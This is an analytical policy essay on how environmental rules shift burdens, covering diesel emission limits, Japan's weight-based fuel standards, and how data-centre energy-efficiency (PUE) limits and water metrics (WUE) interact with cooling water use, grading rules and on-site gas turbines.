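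Unlike regulators under the Clean Air Act, who had not limited water pollution, the European Union did limit the other pollutant from the same cars, nitrogen oxides, but it set a looser limit for diesel. The Euro 4 standard, which took effect in 2005, allowed a diesel car to emit 0.25 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre and a petrol car 0.08. Regulators also checked compliance with a laboratory test that manufacturers knew in advance, and on the road many diesels emitted several times the limit. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its cars carried software that could recognise the test.

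It is hard to establish how much of this was displacement. Most European countries had long taxed diesel more lightly than petrol, largely to help hauliers, and diesel engines improved greatly in the 1990s, so sales would have risen without a carbon target. Britain is a better test because it taxed the two fuels at much the same rate. It tied its annual car tax to carbon dioxide in 2001, and diesel's share of new cars rose from about one in seven in 2000 to half in 2012. But the better engines reached Britain in the same years, and one country's sales aren't enough to separate their effect from the tax's. The carbon rules very likely added to Europe's nitrogen oxides, but there is no comparison like Gibson's to show by how much.

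### Cars that gained weight

Japan sets fuel-economy targets for cars, in kilometres per litre, by weight class, with lower targets for heavier classes. Adding a few kilograms to a car just below a class boundary would therefore give it an easier target.

Regulators adjusted the target for weight because a single target for all cars would have required much larger and more expensive improvements from makers of large cars than from makers of small ones. The United States makes a similar allowance for the area between a car's wheels. But the weight allowance also lets manufacturers comply by making their cars heavier.

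Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, looked for the bunching that a step of this kind should produce, using data on every new model on sale in Japan from 2001 to 2013. From 2001 to 2008, there were more than twice as many models at each step as at the weights around it, and the clusters were tight enough to see in 10-kilogram intervals. When the steps changed in 2009, the clusters moved to the new ones, which is hard to explain by anything except the rule. The carmakers were far more precise than Pakistan's taxpayers, most of whom did not respond to a notch.

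In their 2014 working paper, Ito and Sallee estimate that the rule made 10% of models heavier, by an average of 110 kilograms. The extra weight increases fuel use, which works against the rule's goal. It also makes cars more dangerous to people outside them, and Ito and Sallee estimate the loss from the likely deaths at around $1 billion a year.

In the same data, the mean weight of the models on sale rose by 236 kilograms between 2001 and 2013. The rule's effect, averaged over all models, is only 11 kilograms, and some of that was probably already present in 2001 because a rule of this type had been in force since 1979. Japanese models therefore grew heavier mostly for other reasons. Without the clusters at the steps, critics and defenders of the fuel standard could have disagreed over whether it caused all of the increase or none of it.

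In Ito and Sallee's simulations, the weight-based rule was more efficient than a flat target that every car had to meet, because it spread the cost of complying more evenly. A flat target with credit trading between carmakers did better still, at about half the cost of the weight-based rule. Trading also evens out the costs, and a flat target gives carmakers no reason to add weight.

### When the shift is large

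These cases are a skewed sample, since economists tend to study rules they suspect of going wrong. But they suggest that displacement is likely to be large where a substitute is cheap, where nobody watches it closely, and where the same person or company controls both quantities.

The best evidence on cost comes from the work on chlorinated solvents that Gibson cites. The plants studied didn't shift their releases in response to the Clean Air Act, but they did when the price of hazardous-waste disposal changed. Whether a plant moves its waste seems to depend on what each outlet costs. Pollution control gives plants a continuing reason to look for a cheaper outlet, because for most technologies its running costs, such as energy and waste disposal, are between 33% and 100% of the price of the equipment.

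Water monitoring was sparse in the years Gibson studied. The Clean Water Act's list of priority pollutants had 126 chemicals, against 689 in the inventory, and ash from coal plants was exempt from many of the waste-dumping rules. In 2015 the EPA wrote new wastewater rules for power plants that specifically targeted waste from air-pollution equipment. Europe's experience with diesel suggests that such a second limit works only as well as the test used to check compliance. Weak monitoring also affected how states acted. A county's status depended on its monitors, so states pressured the factories within a kilometre of a failing monitor and largely left the rest alone.

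The clearest evidence that common control matters is Gibson's comparison of companies. Air emissions rose at plants that shared an owner with a regulated plant. A rise at plants in the same state, whoever owned them, would have meant that competitors were picking up the lost production, but he found none. A company that owns both plants can move work between them by changing a production schedule, whereas customers have to find a new supplier. For goods that travel well, that supplier may be in another state or country, where Gibson's test would not have detected the shift.

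## Does limiting a data centre's energy overhead raise its water use?

A limit on PUE could raise a data centre's water use, but it won't do so everywhere, because some ways of saving cooling energy save water too. The effect depends largely on how the operator cooled the building before the limit and on what the local climate allows. Shifting the burden to water seems easy because the company that pays for the electricity also decides how much water to evaporate, often by choosing a single piece of cooling equipment. Water is also usually cheap, and few governments keep good records of how much data centres use.

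### How the heat gets out

Cooling systems have to carry heat outdoors for as long as the servers run. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) describes a common arrangement with three loops of fluid. Air or liquid picks up heat from the servers and passes it to a loop of chilled water. The chilled water passes it to an outdoor loop, which releases it into the air.

Heat flows by itself only from warmer things to cooler ones. Air-cooled servers typically receive air at about 25 °C, and on a summer afternoon the air outside is hotter than that. The operator then needs a chiller, a refrigeration machine like the one in a household fridge, whose compressor uses electricity to pump heat from a cold loop to a hot one. The hot loop has to be warmer than whatever takes the heat away, and the compressor needs more electricity as the temperature gap between the loops widens.

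Evaporation narrows that gap. In a cooling tower, warm water falls through a stream of outside air and part of it evaporates. Evaporating one litre absorbs about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, nearly sixty times what a litre absorbs when it warms by 10 °C. Evaporation can also cool water below the temperature of the air. On a 35 °C afternoon with 40% humidity, a perfect tower would cool its water to about 25 °C, and real towers come within a few degrees of that. A dry cooler, which blows the same air over sealed pipes, can't cool water below 35 °C, and by Masanet's rule of thumb it reaches only about 40 °C.

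For an ideal chiller, the electricity needed to move one unit of heat is

(T_hot − T_cold) / T_cold,

with both temperatures in kelvin. Suppose the cold loop is at 10 °C, and the hot side is at 35 °C with a tower and 50 °C with a dry cooler. To move 100 kilowatt-hours of heat, the ideal chiller needs about 9 kilowatt-hours of electricity with the tower and 14 with the dry cooler. Real chillers need more than this in both cases, but the dry one still pays a penalty of roughly this proportion.

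When it is cool enough outside, the operator can switch off the compressor, which engineers call free cooling. Some sites blow filtered outside air through the server rooms. Others bypass the chiller and cool the water directly in a tower or dry cooler. Either way, cooling uses electricity only for fans and pumps. If the chiller normally sheds its heat through a cooling tower, blowing in outside air also saves water.

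Cooling systems that operators sometimes call "closed loop" can still consume water. Filling the loops takes very little. Masanet estimates that a site with 100 megawatts of computing equipment needs 0.5 to 1.5 million litres to fill its chilled-water loop, about what three to eight American homes use indoors in a year. But some closed loops end in a tower that sprays water over the outside of the pipes, and some "dry" coolers spray water to cool the incoming air on hot days. Both evaporate water for as long as the sprays are on.

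### Adding up the water

PUE and WUE both divide by the energy that the computing equipment uses, one starting from the site's total energy and the other from its litres of water, so they can be combined. Indirect water goes mostly to cooling the steam that drives the power plants' turbines. If the plants consume w litres for every kilowatt-hour they supply, the total water behind one kilowatt-hour of computing is

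WUE + PUE × w.

A lower PUE therefore saves indirect water unless w is zero. When an operator switches to a system with a lower PUE and a higher WUE, total water use rises only if WUE increases by more than w times the fall in PUE. According to Masanet, published values of w for most kinds of power plant range from zero to just under 5 litres.

### One building in Michigan, cooled three ways

Alston, Love and Haider (2026), in *Data Center Cooling Choices Shift Water Impacts Across the Grid*, calculated these quantities for a hypothetical data centre near Detroit, with 200 megawatts of computing equipment running all year. They compared a chiller with a cooling tower, a chiller with dry cooling, and a hybrid that uses outside air on suitable days and a chiller with a cooling tower on the rest.

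The computing equipment uses 1.752 terawatt-hours a year (200 megawatts × 8,760 hours). Dividing each system's electricity and direct water use by that figure gives its PUE and WUE.

| | Chiller with tower | Hybrid | Chiller with dry cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (TWh a year) | 3.08 | 2.76 | 4.06 |
| Direct water (million m³) | 6.45 | 3.20 | 0.21 |
| Indirect water (million m³) | 4.48 | 3.98 | 5.91 |
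| Total water (million m³) | 10.93 | 7.19 | 6.12 |
| PUE | 1.76 | 1.58 | 2.32 |
| WUE (litres per kWh) | 3.7 | 1.8 | 0.12 |

Replacing the tower with dry cooling cuts direct water use by 97%, or 6.24 million cubic metres. It also raises the site's electricity use by 32%, and power plants consume 1.43 million cubic metres more water to supply the extra power. This offsets a little under a quarter of the water saved on site, so total water use still falls by 44%.

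That result depends on where the electricity comes from. In the Michigan model, w is about 1.45 litres. If the extra power came entirely from wind, w would be close to zero and dry cooling would cut total water use by 97%. If w were 4 litres, the saving would shrink to 12%. Dry cooling would increase total water use only if w exceeded 6.4 litres, which is more than almost any power plant consumes.

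Hydropower is the exception, because analysts disagree about how much of the evaporation from reservoirs to attribute to electricity. Masanet cites two estimates for American hydropower from the same source, 4.3 and 84 litres per kilowatt-hour. The lower one subtracts the evaporation that would have happened without the dam and divides the rest among all the reservoir's uses. Alston and colleagues use zero, arguing that running the turbines hardly changes how much a reservoir evaporates. Zero seems the right figure for deciding how to cool a new data centre. But anyone who used 84 litres would conclude that dry cooling on a hydropower grid wastes enormous amounts of water.

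Dry cooling also changes where water is consumed. Alston and colleagues simulated the Michigan grid hour by hour, with and without the data centre, to find which generators supplied the extra power, and assigned each generator's water use to its river basin. In a second scenario, they modelled three proposed developments in southeast Michigan that would use cooling towers and have a combined peak demand of 4,625 megawatts. Power plants accounted for 43% of the water use. In six basins that contain none of the three sites, the share of available water consumed rose by up to 1.5 percentage points. One of these was already among the more heavily used basins in the comparison, and its extra consumption came mostly between July and September, when rivers are low and demand for power is high. A local water permit for a data centre would not cover this consumption in other basins.

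The model locates water use only roughly, because it divides Michigan's grid into just four regions and sets the capacity of the lines between them high enough to prevent most congestion. Its results are more reliable for showing that water use moves to other basins than for identifying which ones.

The absolute figures are also on the high side. For both year-round chiller systems, Alston and colleagues used the worst PUE and WUE from the ranges that a US Department of Energy report gives for midsize data centres. The PUE, 1.76, is far above the EU average of 1.36. For the hybrid, they used the best values on outside-air days and the worst on other days, which biases the comparison in its favour. But they applied a strict rule that allowed outside air only on days with an average humidity of 70% or less, so the hybrid used it on 68% of days in May but only 3% in December, when the air is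 cold but damp. Real operators can use cold outside air far more often by mixing it with warm air from the servers.

Better equipment would change the percentages, but dry cooling would probably still use less water in total. In warm weather, a tower has to evaporate about 1.5 litres to remove a kilowatt-hour of heat. Even in the worst case, dry cooling needs only 0.56 kilowatt-hours more electricity for each kilowatt-hour of computing, and Michigan's power plants use about 0.8 litres of water to generate that.

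### Who would use more water to meet a limit?

A PUE limit instead pushes operators to use less electricity, and the effect on water depends on their existing cooling system. An operator with the dry system in the table could cut its PUE from 2.32 to 1.76 by building a tower. That would save 0.98 terawatt-hours a year but raise total water use by 79%, or 4.9 litres for every kilowatt-hour saved. Moving to the hybrid would save more electricity and raise total water use by only 17%, or 0.8 litres per kilowatt-hour saved. An operator that already has the tower and adds outside air lowers its PUE and cuts its total water use by 34%. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, saving energy competes with saving water in the dry building and helps it in the one with the tower.

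Many operators would evaporate water even without a PUE limit, because it is cheaper than dry cooling. If electricity costs 7 cents a kilowatt-hour and water, including sewage charges, costs $2 a cubic metre, the tower in the Michigan model saves about $69 million a year in electricity compared with dry cooling and uses about $12 million of water. Leaving aside the price of the equipment, water would have to cost $11 a cubic metre to cancel the saving. Most of the water that such sites evaporate is a coverage gap, because the operator would have used it with or without a PUE limit.

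An energy limit is more likely to raise water use at sites that have avoided water for reasons other than price. Small data centres often use simple refrigeration units that need no water. Other sites may have no spare water supply, a company promise to use less water, or neighbours who object. For an operator that already has dry coolers, adding sprays to cool the incoming air is a much smaller job than building a cooling tower, and it would lower the PUE on the days when it is worst. If the site narrowly missed the limit, sprays could be the obvious fix.

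*AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google redesigned a planned data centre in Uruguay after the country's worst drought in seven decades. The original plan would have used up to 7.6 million litres of drinking water a day, and the public objected. Google switched from evaporative cooling to air cooling, which needs more electricity. This moved the burden from water to energy, and a PUE limit might do the reverse. The case suggests that a company can substitute one for the other at the planning stage.

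If Uruguay had also had a strict PUE limit, Google would have had to keep both water use and energy overhead low, which was hard with the cooling technology of the time. Newer technology makes this easier.

### Hotter water

Most of the trade-off comes from the chiller, which air-cooled servers need because their air must be fairly cool. The chips that train and run AI models give off too much heat in too small a space for air to carry away, so operators are moving to liquid cooling, in which water flows through metal plates attached to the chips. Water removes heat so much better than air that it can arrive quite hot, and Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips accept it at up to 45 °C. By Masanet's rule of thumb, a dry cooler can produce water at 45 °C whenever the outside air is below 40 °C, so the site needs neither a chiller nor evaporation for most of the year in most climates.

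Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, simulated liquid cooling in 57 cities across 19 climate zones. If the water reached the racks at 33 °C, systems that evaporate water could run without chillers for at least 99.5% of the year in every zone. Dry systems needed 49 °C to do the same, and Abu Dhabi was the only city that needed more, at 50 °C. At 45 °C, dry systems could meet that standard on 77% of the world's land area.

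Evaporative cooling still used a lot of water where operators relied on it. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) ranged from 0.38 to 2.63 litres per kilowatt-hour, with the highest values in hot, dry climates. These figures exclude indirect water use.

Dry cooling used no water on site and had a lower PUE than evaporative cooling in about three-quarters of 589 combinations of climate zone and water temperature. Its median PUE was 1.075, against 1.083 for evaporative cooling. Zhang and colleagues explain that an evaporative system's spray pumps must run at constant power, whereas a dry system's fans use very little power when they turn slowly. At high water temperatures the fans can turn slowly, so the dry system has a slightly lower PUE.

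The three-quarters figure overstates how well dry cooling performs at most sites today, because it gives equal weight to every temperature from 20 °C to 50 °C. Many of the combinations in which dry cooling performs better involve water hotter than operators normally use. At 30 °C, a common setting, evaporation saved 33% to 56% of cooling energy compared with an air-cooled design, and dry cooling saved 25% to 50%. Hotter water also makes today's chips draw more power, which raises energy use without raising PUE. Counting that extra power, Zhang and colleagues found that an evaporative site in San Francisco would use the least energy with water at 21 °C.

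The trade-off therefore remains, but it is much smaller than in the Michigan example. Neither system's PUE exceeded 1.2 in any of the 589 combinations. The highest PUE for dry cooling was 1.191, so the operator of such a site could meet a limit of 1.2 without evaporating water, whatever the climate.

This assumes very good electrical equipment. Zhang and colleagues allow only 2% for combined losses in backup power, distribution and lighting, while Masanet uses 10% for electrical losses in one example. With losses that high, the worst dry case comes to about 1.27, although the median stays below 1.16. In many AI data centres, liquid also cools only the hottest components, and air cools the rest of each rack. Removing that remaining heat requires cooler air, which still takes a chiller in a warm place.

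Operators of evaporative systems can also choose the outside temperature above which the sprays run. In their main results, Zhang and colleagues assume a threshold of 1 °C, which gives a median WUE of 1.21. Raising the threshold to 20 °C cuts the median to 0.37, and raising it to 30 °C cuts it to 0.03. Two identical buildings in the same city could therefore report very different water use because of this one software setting. If a site is close to its PUE limit and spraying saves electricity, lowering the threshold is an easy way to comply.

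### Germany's limits

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 set the country's first efficiency standards for data centres. In 2026, the government proposed easing some of them. *Data centre update*, by the law firm Gleiss Lutz, compares the original limits with the proposed ones.

| Data centre | 2023 Act | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Opened before 1 July 2026: limit from July 2027 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
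| Opened before 1 July 2026: limit from July 2030 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Opened on or after 1 July 2026 | 1.2, within two years of opening | 1.2, within four years of opening |

The German federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026), defines a data centre as a site with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. It defines PUE as a yearly figure, which evens out the difference between summer and winter.

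The cabinet adopted the bill on 24 June 2026, and parliament first debated it in late September. In *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt*, published on a German news site on 23 October, Leonard Burtscher (2026) expected parliament to pass the bill in November. The right-hand column shows the government's proposal, which parliament could change.

An earlier draft would have made a larger change by judging new data centres on their design PUE, which engineers calculate before construction, instead of the PUE measured in operation. Operators would have preferred this because measured PUE depends partly on how busy their customers keep the servers, which operators can't control. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) objected, and the cabinet dropped the idea.

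Whether a rule limits design PUE or measured PUE also affects water use. A design limit affects which equipment an operator installs but has little effect on how the operator runs it. A limit on measured PUE applies every year, so an operator about to miss it has a reason to run its sprays longer. Limiting measured PUE is better for saving energy, since an operator could otherwise install efficient equipment and run it badly, but it also makes it easier to cut energy use by using more water.

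Apart from PUE, the Act's main duties for operators concern waste heat and renewable electricity, and none of these limits water use. The waste-heat rule may still save some water, because an operator that sends a fifth of its heat to a district heating network has a fifth less to release outdoors. New sites have to reuse 10% of their energy, rising to 20% for those opened from July 2028. The bill would excuse sites where connecting to a heat network isn't technically or economically viable, which Gleiss Lutz expects to be common. Existing German data centres reuse only about 3%, according to Burtscher.

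In Germany's climate, a new site should be able to reach 1.2 with little or no evaporation, especially if it uses liquid cooling. The older sites are a bigger risk. About a third of the data centres that reported individually to the new public register have a PUE above 1.5, and their owners will have to lower it in buildings designed around air cooling. Many can start with cheap fixes that save water or use none, such as sealing gaps between hot and cold air or letting the server rooms run warmer. Owners who have already done all this may turn to water sprays. The bill would make that less likely by relaxing the limits for older sites, though its purpose is to reduce costs.

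### China and Singapore

China's PUE targets are about as strict as Germany's limit for new sites. In July 2024 the Chinese government asked for new and expanded large data centres to reach a PUE of 1.25 or less by the end of 2025, and for projects in its national computing hubs to stay at or below 1.2. But several of those hubs are in the dry north and west, and Akinade and colleagues report that 72% of China's data-centre capacity is in water-scarce regions.

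Zhang and colleagues found that evaporative cooling keeps its energy advantage up to higher water temperatures in dry climates, because dry air makes evaporation work better. A strict PUE target therefore rewards evaporation most in some of the places where water is scarcest. These regions also have long, cold winters, when operators can cool with outside air and need neither water nor a chiller, so the risk is mainly in summer. Zhang and colleagues estimate that if AI used half of Chinese data centres' electricity in 2028 and relied entirely on evaporative liquid cooling, it would consume about 192 billion litres of water a year on site. The estimate doesn't predict how many AI sites will choose evaporation.

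Singapore is hot and humid all year, so operators there can rarely cool ordinary servers with outside air. Its government required a PUE of 1.3 or less from companies applying to build under a 2022 pilot scheme, and in 2024 it set the same figure as a goal for every data centre within ten years. The target applies at full computing load, which makes it closer to a design value than Germany's yearly average. Meeting it with air-cooled servers and dry chillers would be very hard, so operators in Singapore have a stronger reason than German ones to use cooling towers. But evaporation was already the cheapest option in a climate where chillers run all year, so it is unclear how much of Singapore's cooling water use, if any, results from the PUE target.

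### From possible to proven

The case that PUE limits raise water use rests on engineering and prices. Alston et al. and Zhang et al. compare cooling systems but don't test whether a law led anyone to switch between them. Showing that would take a comparison like Gibson's, between sites that a limit covers and sites that it doesn't.

Germany can't supply that evidence yet, because its first PUE limits take effect in July 2027. Its public register opened in August 2026, but Burtscher describes the public record of German data centres' electricity and water use as full of gaps. He counts 319 data centres that published their figures under their own names and 166 that reported anonymously, out of an estimated 2,000 that have to report. The sites that do report may also have better figures than those that don't.

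The German law will allow a useful comparison. A data centre that opened in June 2026 will have to reach a PUE of 1.3 by 2030, or 1.4 under the bill, while one that opened a few weeks later in the same city will have to reach 1.2. Both have the same weather and would probably pay similar prices for electricity and water. If a stricter limit makes operators evaporate more water, the later sites should have a higher WUE, and the gap should be widest where dry cooling is hardest.

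The comparison would have several weaknesses. Operators knew the date well in advance, and some may have hurried to open before it. Newer sites are also more likely to use liquid cooling, which lowers both ratios for reasons unrelated to the law. Few large sites will have opened close enough to the date to compare, so a few unusual buildings could determine the result. The comparison also requires operators to report their water use, which most have not yet done publicly.

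## What do energy and water ratios leave uncounted?

If every data centre published accurate PUE and WUE figures each year, the public would know how much energy and water each site uses per kilowatt-hour its servers draw, but not whether the servers draw more than they need or how much the site uses in total. Some of these omissions are only gaps in coverage, but others let an operator improve its score without saving energy or water. A rule that rewards the score could therefore shift a burden onto something the ratio doesn't measure.

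### Energy that moves into the servers

PUE counts every kilowatt-hour that reaches the computing equipment as useful. Suppose a site's servers use 100 gigawatt-hours a year and its overhead uses 30, for a total of 130 and a PUE of 1.30. The operator then runs the cooling water warmer. The chillers do less work and overhead falls to 25, but the servers now use 106. The PUE improves to 1.24, but the site uses 131 gigawatt-hours, slightly more than before.

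Warm servers use more power because transistors leak a little current even when off, and leak more when hot. Zhang and colleagues accounted for this using measurements of chips training a machine-learning model. They found that an evaporative site in Hong Kong used the least total energy with water at 31 °C, ten degrees warmer than the best temperature in San Francisco. Even warmer water could still lower the PUE, but the servers' extra consumption outweighed the saving. San Francisco's best temperature is lower because its cool air already lets a site run without chillers for much of the year, so warming the water saves little.

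If a PUE limit pushed an operator past the best temperature, the additional server energy would be displacement. An operator that pays for all of the electricity would lose money this way, so it has less reason to do it. But in a colocation data centre, the operator cools the building and is responsible for the PUE, while customers install their own servers and typically pay for the power those servers draw. The operator could therefore improve its score at the customers' expense. This is a risk rather than a documented practice, and it may fade, since Zhang and colleagues expect better chip cooling to weaken the link between water temperature and server power.

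WUE has the same denominator, computing energy. Brand and To (2026), in *In Hot Water*, warn that an operator who cares only about WUE may stop trying to save this energy, or even use more of it, because a larger denominator lowers the ratio. The incentive to use more is weaker than they suggest, because additional server energy turns into heat, and a site that evaporates water to remove the heat will use more water too. WUE would fall only if the extra heat were removed without evaporation, for example in winter.

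Water usage effectiveness (WUE), the litres of water a site uses per kilowatt-hour of computing, can miss water saved by more efficient computing. A site that uses 100 gigawatt-hours for computing and 40 million litres of water has a WUE of 0.40. If the operator finds a way to do the same work with 80 gigawatt-hours, and water use falls in proportion, to 32 million litres, the WUE is still 0.40 even though the site uses a fifth less water.

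### Growth

A ratio also leaves out how much computing a site does. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… of XXX supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), a draft from March, estimates that lowering a data centre's PUE from 1.6 to 1.2 can cut its electricity use by 25%. That is correct if the servers use the same energy as before. If more computing raises the servers' energy use by a third, the site uses as much electricity at 1.2 as it did at 1.6.

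Growth in computing can outweigh gains in water efficiency. Amazon reported a WUE of 0.15 for 2024, 17% better than the year before, according to Brand and To. If its computing energy grew by more than about 20% that year, its data centres still used more water. Microsoft says it cut its WUE by more than 80% between the early 2000s and 2023, but Zhang and colleagues note that its on-site water use rose by 34% while it was developing its first AI tools.

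Google's data centres in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, consumed about 1.3 billion litres of water in 2021, or 29% of the city's water use. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) measures litres used per kilowatt-hour of computing energy, so a resident couldn't tell from it, however low it was, whether the site takes a third of the city's supply or a negligible share.

Most of this growth reflects a gap in what the ratios cover. However, Onitiu and colleagues suspect that good scores could encourage bigger sites, and one figure they cite shows how. European data centres above 10 megawatts have an average PUE of 1.21, against 1.36 overall, so a company can improve its average by moving work into larger buildings. But the move would usually save energy for the same amount of computing, and it would raise total energy use only if the company then did more computing.

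### What counts as water, and where the meter sits

The numbers also depend on definitions, which the EU has been changing. From August 2027, its new rating scheme will grade data centres from A to G on both PUE and WUE. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (March 2026) replace potable water with freshwater among the quantities that operators report, and use freshwater to calculate the WUE grade. The Commission says the change matches EU water law, so that the label can also be used under that law.

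Potable water is fit to drink, while freshwater also includes untreated river water and groundwater. Suppose a site's servers use 100 gigawatt-hours a year, and the site takes 5 million litres from the tap and 50 million from a river. Its WUE would be 0.05 if only potable water counted, well inside the limit of 0.10 for an A, but 0.55 if all freshwater counted, which earns a D. The site takes the same amount from the river either way, so the new definition closes a gap.

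The grade counts only freshwater, so it excludes seawater and, depending on the definition, may exclude treated wastewater. Where a country has defined freshwater in its own law, operators there must use that definition, so identical sites in two countries could earn different grades. Switching to wastewater usually relieves the local supply, which is the rule's purpose. In a dry region, though, a river may depend on the treated wastewater that towns return to it, and a data centre that evaporates this water takes it from users downstream. That loss would be displacement if the operator had switched to improve its grade.

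The second change moves the point where operators must meter computing energy. Power reaches the servers through a battery system called an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), then through power distribution units, which divide it among the racks that hold the servers. Some of the power turns into heat at each step. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) required operators to meter computing energy at the UPS, or at the distribution unit if they had no UPS. The draft of July 2026 requires them to meter it at the rack, according to the law firm Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026).

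Moving the meter closer to the servers reclassifies the losses in between as overhead. Suppose a site uses 134 gigawatt-hours, of which 100 pass through the distribution units and 98 reach the racks. Its PUE rises from 1.34 to 1.37, moving it from C to D. Its WUE also rises by 2%, because it has the same denominator. A smaller denominator can only make PUE figures worse, although Linklaters expects rack-level metering to improve them. The new figure is more accurate and gives operators a reason to cut the losses. It doesn't solve the problem of warm servers, because the rack's meter still counts power lost to leakage or used by the servers' built-in fans as computing.

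Under a third change, operators that use heat pumps to raise the temperature of waste heat before selling it to a district network may subtract the pumps' electricity from their total. If a site uses 130 gigawatt-hours, including 100 for computing and 6 for heat pumps, the deduction improves its ratio from 1.30 to 1.24 and its grade from C to B, although the grid still has to deliver all 130 gigawatt-hours. Without the deduction, supplying heat that might replace somebody's gas boiler would worsen the operator's ratio.

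None of these changes moves a burden by itself, but they can change a site's grade while the site stays the same, so anyone who compares scores from before and after the changes has to recalculate them. The definitions will matter more if the EU attaches limits to them. ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) reports that the EU is consulting on minimum performance standards for data centres until 14 December 2026.

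### Cold months and hot afternoons

Brand and To describe two other ways WUE can mislead. It ignores where the water comes from, which the EU's freshwater definition only partly corrects. It also varies with the seasons. At one medium-sized site in Maryland, it ranged from 1.3 to 2.5 litres per kilowatt-hour over a year, so a company free to choose its reporting period could halve its apparent water use by measuring in January.

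EU rules largely prevent data centres from reporting only cool months because reports cover a full calendar year. The 2024 regulation has an exception for new sites, which report only on the months they have been running. A data centre that opens in October could therefore base its first WUE and PUE on three cool months.

A full-year average still doesn't show the days of highest demand. Cooling needs the most water in the hottest hours, when other demand is also high, and a water company has to size its pipes, pumps and treatment works for those days. Akinade and colleagues report that the peak daily demand of typical public water users is 1.5 to 2.5 times their average, while for data centres it is 3 to more than 30 times. A Microsoft site in Wisconsin asked for up to 2.6 million litres a day, although it expected to average only about 87,000.

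The sites with the highest ratios of peak to average water use are those that use little water over the year. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) examines a large data centre in Phoenix with cooling towers and a nearly constant computing load. Its WUE in the peak month was only 1.46 times the average, because towers evaporate water all year. Sites that spray water only in hot weather use much less in total, but they use nearly all of it at the worst time.

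Consider two sites whose servers each use 360 gigawatt-hours a year. One has a cooling tower that evaporates a million litres on an average day and 1.5 million on the hottest. The other has dry coolers with sprays, which use 1.2 million litres a day on the 30 hottest days and none on other days. The first has a WUE of 1.01 and gets a G, the worst grade. The second has a WUE of 0.10 and gets an A. Yet the water company needs to reserve only a fifth less capacity for the second site.

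The A is a fair grade for total water use, since the second site uses a tenth as much. But if an operator with purely dry cooling added the sprays to meet a PUE limit, it would create a summer peak in water use and still earn an A for water. The annual WUE would barely reflect this shift. A regulator would need daily figures to see it, and most operators disclose only annual totals, often for the whole company.

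### Power made on site

Neither ratio counts air pollution. PUE treats a kilowatt-hour from a wind farm the same as one from a gas turbine on site. This matters now because connecting a large data centre to the grid can take years, and some developers generate their own power to open sooner. Gas-fired capacity in development to directly supply American data centres nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, to 189 gigawatts.

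In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used satellites to measure pollution from gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, near the Tennessee state line. The turbines power Colossus 2, a data centre of the AI company SpaceXAI. By May 2026 they had a capacity of about 1.5 gigawatts, comparable to that of the largest American nuclear reactor.

One of the satellites measures nitrogen dioxide over North America every daylight hour. Qiang and colleagues took the amount within 5 kilometres of the turbines and subtracted the amount over similar land 10 to 20 kilometres away, which removes pollution that affects the whole region. They then compared 2026 with the same days and hours in 2024 and 2025. From April to July, the difference rose by an amount equal to about 49% of the earlier average level near the site. Using a second satellite, they found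 that none of 655 other urban locations in the United States had a change as far outside its normal range.

Other evidence points to the turbines. The increase grew as the operator added turbines, spread downwind, and was strongest when the wind was weak. Two nearby gas power plants would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to produce the increase. The evidence for the source is therefore strong, but the estimate of harm depends on models because the satellites measure a whole column of the lower atmosphere, not the air at street level. Qiang and colleagues put the harm at about 4.4 premature deaths a year, more than 80% of them outside Mississippi. A different assumption about how pollution affects health nearly doubles the figure.

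Almost all of the damage comes from turbines without selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which removes most of the nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. These turbines emitted about 0.46 kilograms of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour, compared with 0.04 for turbines with SCR and 0.18 for additional power from the regional grid. Lowering a site's PUE from 1.3 to 1.2 would cut its emissions by about 8%, while fitting SCR to the turbines that lack it would prevent about 88% of the estimated deaths.

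The law did not require it, because Mississippi classed the turbines as mobile sources, which don't need a power station's permit if they will stay in one place for less than 12 months. Federal standards have a similar category for stays of up to 24 months, with looser limits that can be as high as 25 parts per million for eligible new turbines. The operator is also building a permanent gas plant on the same site, and that plant's permit requires SCR, continuous monitoring and an emission limit of 2 parts per million.

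The Environmental Protection Agency set looser federal limits for temporary turbines partly because commenters argued that SCR is too complex for equipment meant to supply power quickly and briefly. Cost figures from Qiang and colleagues support the looser limits for a single stay, since SCR on a new turbine prevents damage worth only about 18% of its cost over one year. Over 30 years it prevents damage worth about one and a half times its cost, but a turbine can spend those years at a series of sites and count as temporary at each. Mississippi set dates by which units must leave and barred new arrivals after 15 July 2026. But its current schedule requires the units with SCR to leave at the end of 2026, while most of those without it may stay until dates between March and July 2027.

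Several of the study's findings favour the operator. The operator fitted selective catalytic reduction (SCR) to 14 mobile units that didn't legally need it, including seven of the first eight. When Qiang and colleagues add sulphur dioxide and soot to the comparison, the fleet does about as much damage per megawatt-hour as the regional grid, which still burns coal.

The pollution is a coverage gap in PUE and WUE. Developers install turbines like these because of the wait for grid connections, and nothing suggests that either ratio influenced the choice. The permit rules, however, may well have caused displacement. They measure how long a turbine stays, and pollution that would have faced strict limits in a permanent plant came instead from equipment in a looser legal category. Across the state line in Memphis, the permit for the Colossus 1 site requires SCR on 15 turbines of a model that the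 Mississippi fleet also uses, so stricter rules were workable. But evidence is lacking on what the operator would have done had Mississippi imposed them. It might have fitted SCR to every unit or waited for the permanent plant.

Qiang and colleagues propose emission limits that apply to a turbine wherever it is moved, which would remove the advantage of calling it temporary. A federal proposal for temporary turbines reached White House review in October 2026.

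## What does a training-compute threshold measure, and what does distillation take out of it?

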